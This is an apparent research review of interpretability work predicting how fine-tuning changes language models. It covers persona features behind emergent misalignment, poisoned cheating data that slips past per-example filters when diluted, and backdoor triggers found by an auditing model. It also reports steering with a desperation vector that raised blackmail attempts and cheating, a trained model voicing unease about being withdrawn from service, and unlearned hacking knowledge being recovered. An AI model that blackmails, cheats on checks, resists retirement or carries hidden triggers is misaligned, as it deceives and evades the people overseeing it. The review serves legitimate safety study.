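Researchers can compare what features respond to in unrelated models, but they can't simply compare directions, because the models do not share coordinates. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared what features respond to in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features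 made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages from an open collection of training text for the sources of these features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes it plausible that the personas come from ordinary human writing. A stricter test would train a model without such stories and check whether bad code still made it malicious.

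### Persona vectors and the screening of training data

Researchers do not need an autoencoder to follow a trait through training. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy, found by contrasting text that shows the trait with text that does not. If u is such a direction with length 1, the change caused by fine-tuning is

shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · u

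A large positive shift suggests that the model will show more of the trait. To avoid the training altogether, a developer could instead measure how far each training example lies along u and remove those with the highest scores.

Screening of this kind assumes that the effect of an example does not depend much on the rest of the data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it does. They fine-tuned a small open model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, the same as before training. When they diluted these examples with clean ones that had an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was bad, the rate rose to 16% under the grading-script prompt but did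 not change under an ordinary prompt.

They explain this with a simple regression, in which a model attributes the bad trait partly to the task and partly to a trigger, here the unusual prompt:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

In the bad examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data only require that their weights, a for the task and b for the trigger, sum to 1. Training tends to put the weight on the task. The clean examples have the task without the trigger or the trait, so a must be 0 and b must be 1. The model then shows the trait whenever the trigger appears.

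A filter that scored examples one by one would pass all the clean ones, even though adding them created the problem. A trial run on the suspicious examples alone would also have been reassuring. The effect may be smaller in large models trained on more varied data, but any prediction from a persona vector would have to account for how examples combine.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Traits such as toxicity are fairly stable, but a model's behaviour may also depend on something more like a mood. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt it. To get the emotion's direction, the researchers averaged the activations over these stories, subtracted the average for all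 the emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text.

They also tested how the vectors related to the model's preferences. Sonnet chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into ratings like those used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more positively a vector's activation correlated with preference, the more steering with it tended to raise ratings (r = 0.85). Reading and steering matched better here than Zou and colleagues found for utility.

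Steering with the desperation vector also made Sonnet more likely to attempt blackmail in a test and to cheat on tasks, while steering with the calm vector made both less likely. The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike these consistent vectors, and reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. This is a reason to be careful with the word "emotion", but it doesn't affect the steering results.

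Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet with its base model, the version before it was trained as an assistant. Training strengthened quiet emotions, such as "brooding" and "gloomy", and weakened outgoing ones, such as "playful" and "spiteful". When a user asked how Claude felt about being withdrawn from service, the base model's reply was that it would accept the decision, while the trained model's reply mentioned "something unsettling about obsolescence".

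The changes in activation on neutral questions and on emotionally charged ones had a correlation of 0.90, so the changes on neutral questions could have been used to predict much of the change on the others. But that would have required measuring the finished model, and the prediction would have been about activations, not behaviour. The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models.

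### Neurons before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning mostly puts existing parts to new uses, descriptions of those parts made before fine-tuning should still help afterwards. Shone and Dunlap tested this in the second part of their work on neurons. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had hidden backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in the original training.

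The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, three times each, without knowing how they had been trained. It identified the behaviour in 40% of attempts when it could see only the models' outputs. When it could also steer along the main change that fine-tuning had made, it succeeded in 61%, and neuron readings raised this to 75%. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the test prompts mentioned that year, yet the auditor with neuron readings found the behaviour all three times.

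Steering along a single direction produced most of the improvement, and the neurons added a useful amount. Opus 5.5 also judged the answers by comparing them with descriptions of the training. The audit shows that the internal changes reveal what training has done, but predicting the effects of training that hasn't happened yet is harder.

The same research comes closer to such a prediction with unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The researchers tested 23 models that developers had trained to forget facts about hacking. Some did little better than guessing when asked to choose A, B, C or D. But when they compared the probabilities of the answers themselves rather than the letters, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had originally got right.

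Two of the unlearning methods shifted the models' activations in a single direction on questions about hacking. When the researchers removed this shift, the models ranked the right answer first 72–84% of the time, up from 32–47%. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons also brought back some of the right answers.

If the knowledge is only hidden, a little further training should recover it. Deeb and Roger had already seen this in 2024, when they fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other, unrelated facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The internal evidence explains why that could happen. To test whether it also predicts relearning, researchers could rank unlearned models by how much knowledge they still represent and check whether the highest-ranked relearn fastest.

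### Training through reflection

Gurnee and colleagues used a theory of a model's internals to design a new kind of training. The theory is that a model reasons with representations of words it might say. If so, training that changes what the model would say when asked to reflect should also change how it reasons without being asked.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers took 10,000 tasks from Claude's usual training, let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each, and interrupted it at a random point. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and an answer based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They trained Haiku only on these answers, not on better ways to do the tasks, and they never asked it to reflect in the tests.

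In the first test, Haiku had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had made one up. In the second, it played a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant who was supposed to exaggerate risks to raise fees. Scores run from 0 for openly disclosing the deception to 1 for going along with it. After training, the Jacobian lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "truth" before Haiku began to answer. The researchers also repeated both tests with the directions for such words removed:

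| Test | Original | Trained | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The training worked, as the theory predicted. The first test also supports the proposed mechanism, because removing the words undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The second test, which used role-playing, supports it less. Removing the words made both models more deceptive and narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the benefit must have come from something else. The training tasks included programming work in which the model had hidden a failure, which is close to the first test, but the improvement was larger on the second.

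### Traits and circuits as guides to training

So far, the best predictions from circuits have been about how a model responds to particular inputs. Directions and features for broad traits have a better record of predicting the effects of training, but they have also been tested on this more often, and nobody has compared the two approaches on the same case. Predictions from traits are also much vaguer. The toxic persona feature indicated that more bad training data would cause problems, while the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model showed which lists would produce an error and why.

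A trait direction may remain useful after fine-tuning for longer than a circuit diagram because it is a coarser description of the model. The direction still works as long as later parts of the model respond to it in roughly the same way, whereas the diagram can go out of date if a few of its connections change. This advantage probably shrinks with longer training. Wang and colleagues expect that researchers may then need other tools, such as autoencoders trained on both the original and the fine-tuned model.

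They also say that deeper study, perhaps of circuits, may be needed to explain how the persona features interact and lead to particular behaviours. Research on emotions is further along: an earlier study, cited by Sofroniew and colleagues, traced emotional expression to neurons and attention heads and changed a model's tone by intervening on those circuits. Claude Haiku 4.5 has several features for desperation, but only one of them made it attempt blackmail. A developer who tracked "desperation" as a single trait through training could therefore miss a change in which feature was growing.

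Researchers could test whether knowing about circuits improves predictions based on traits alone by asking two teams to predict the results of several fine-tuning runs in advance. One team would see only how the data scored along trait directions, while the other would also see which connections lead into and out of those directions in the original model. Both would predict which kinds of misbehaviour would appear and at what proportion of bad data, since work on the toxic persona feature left both questions open.
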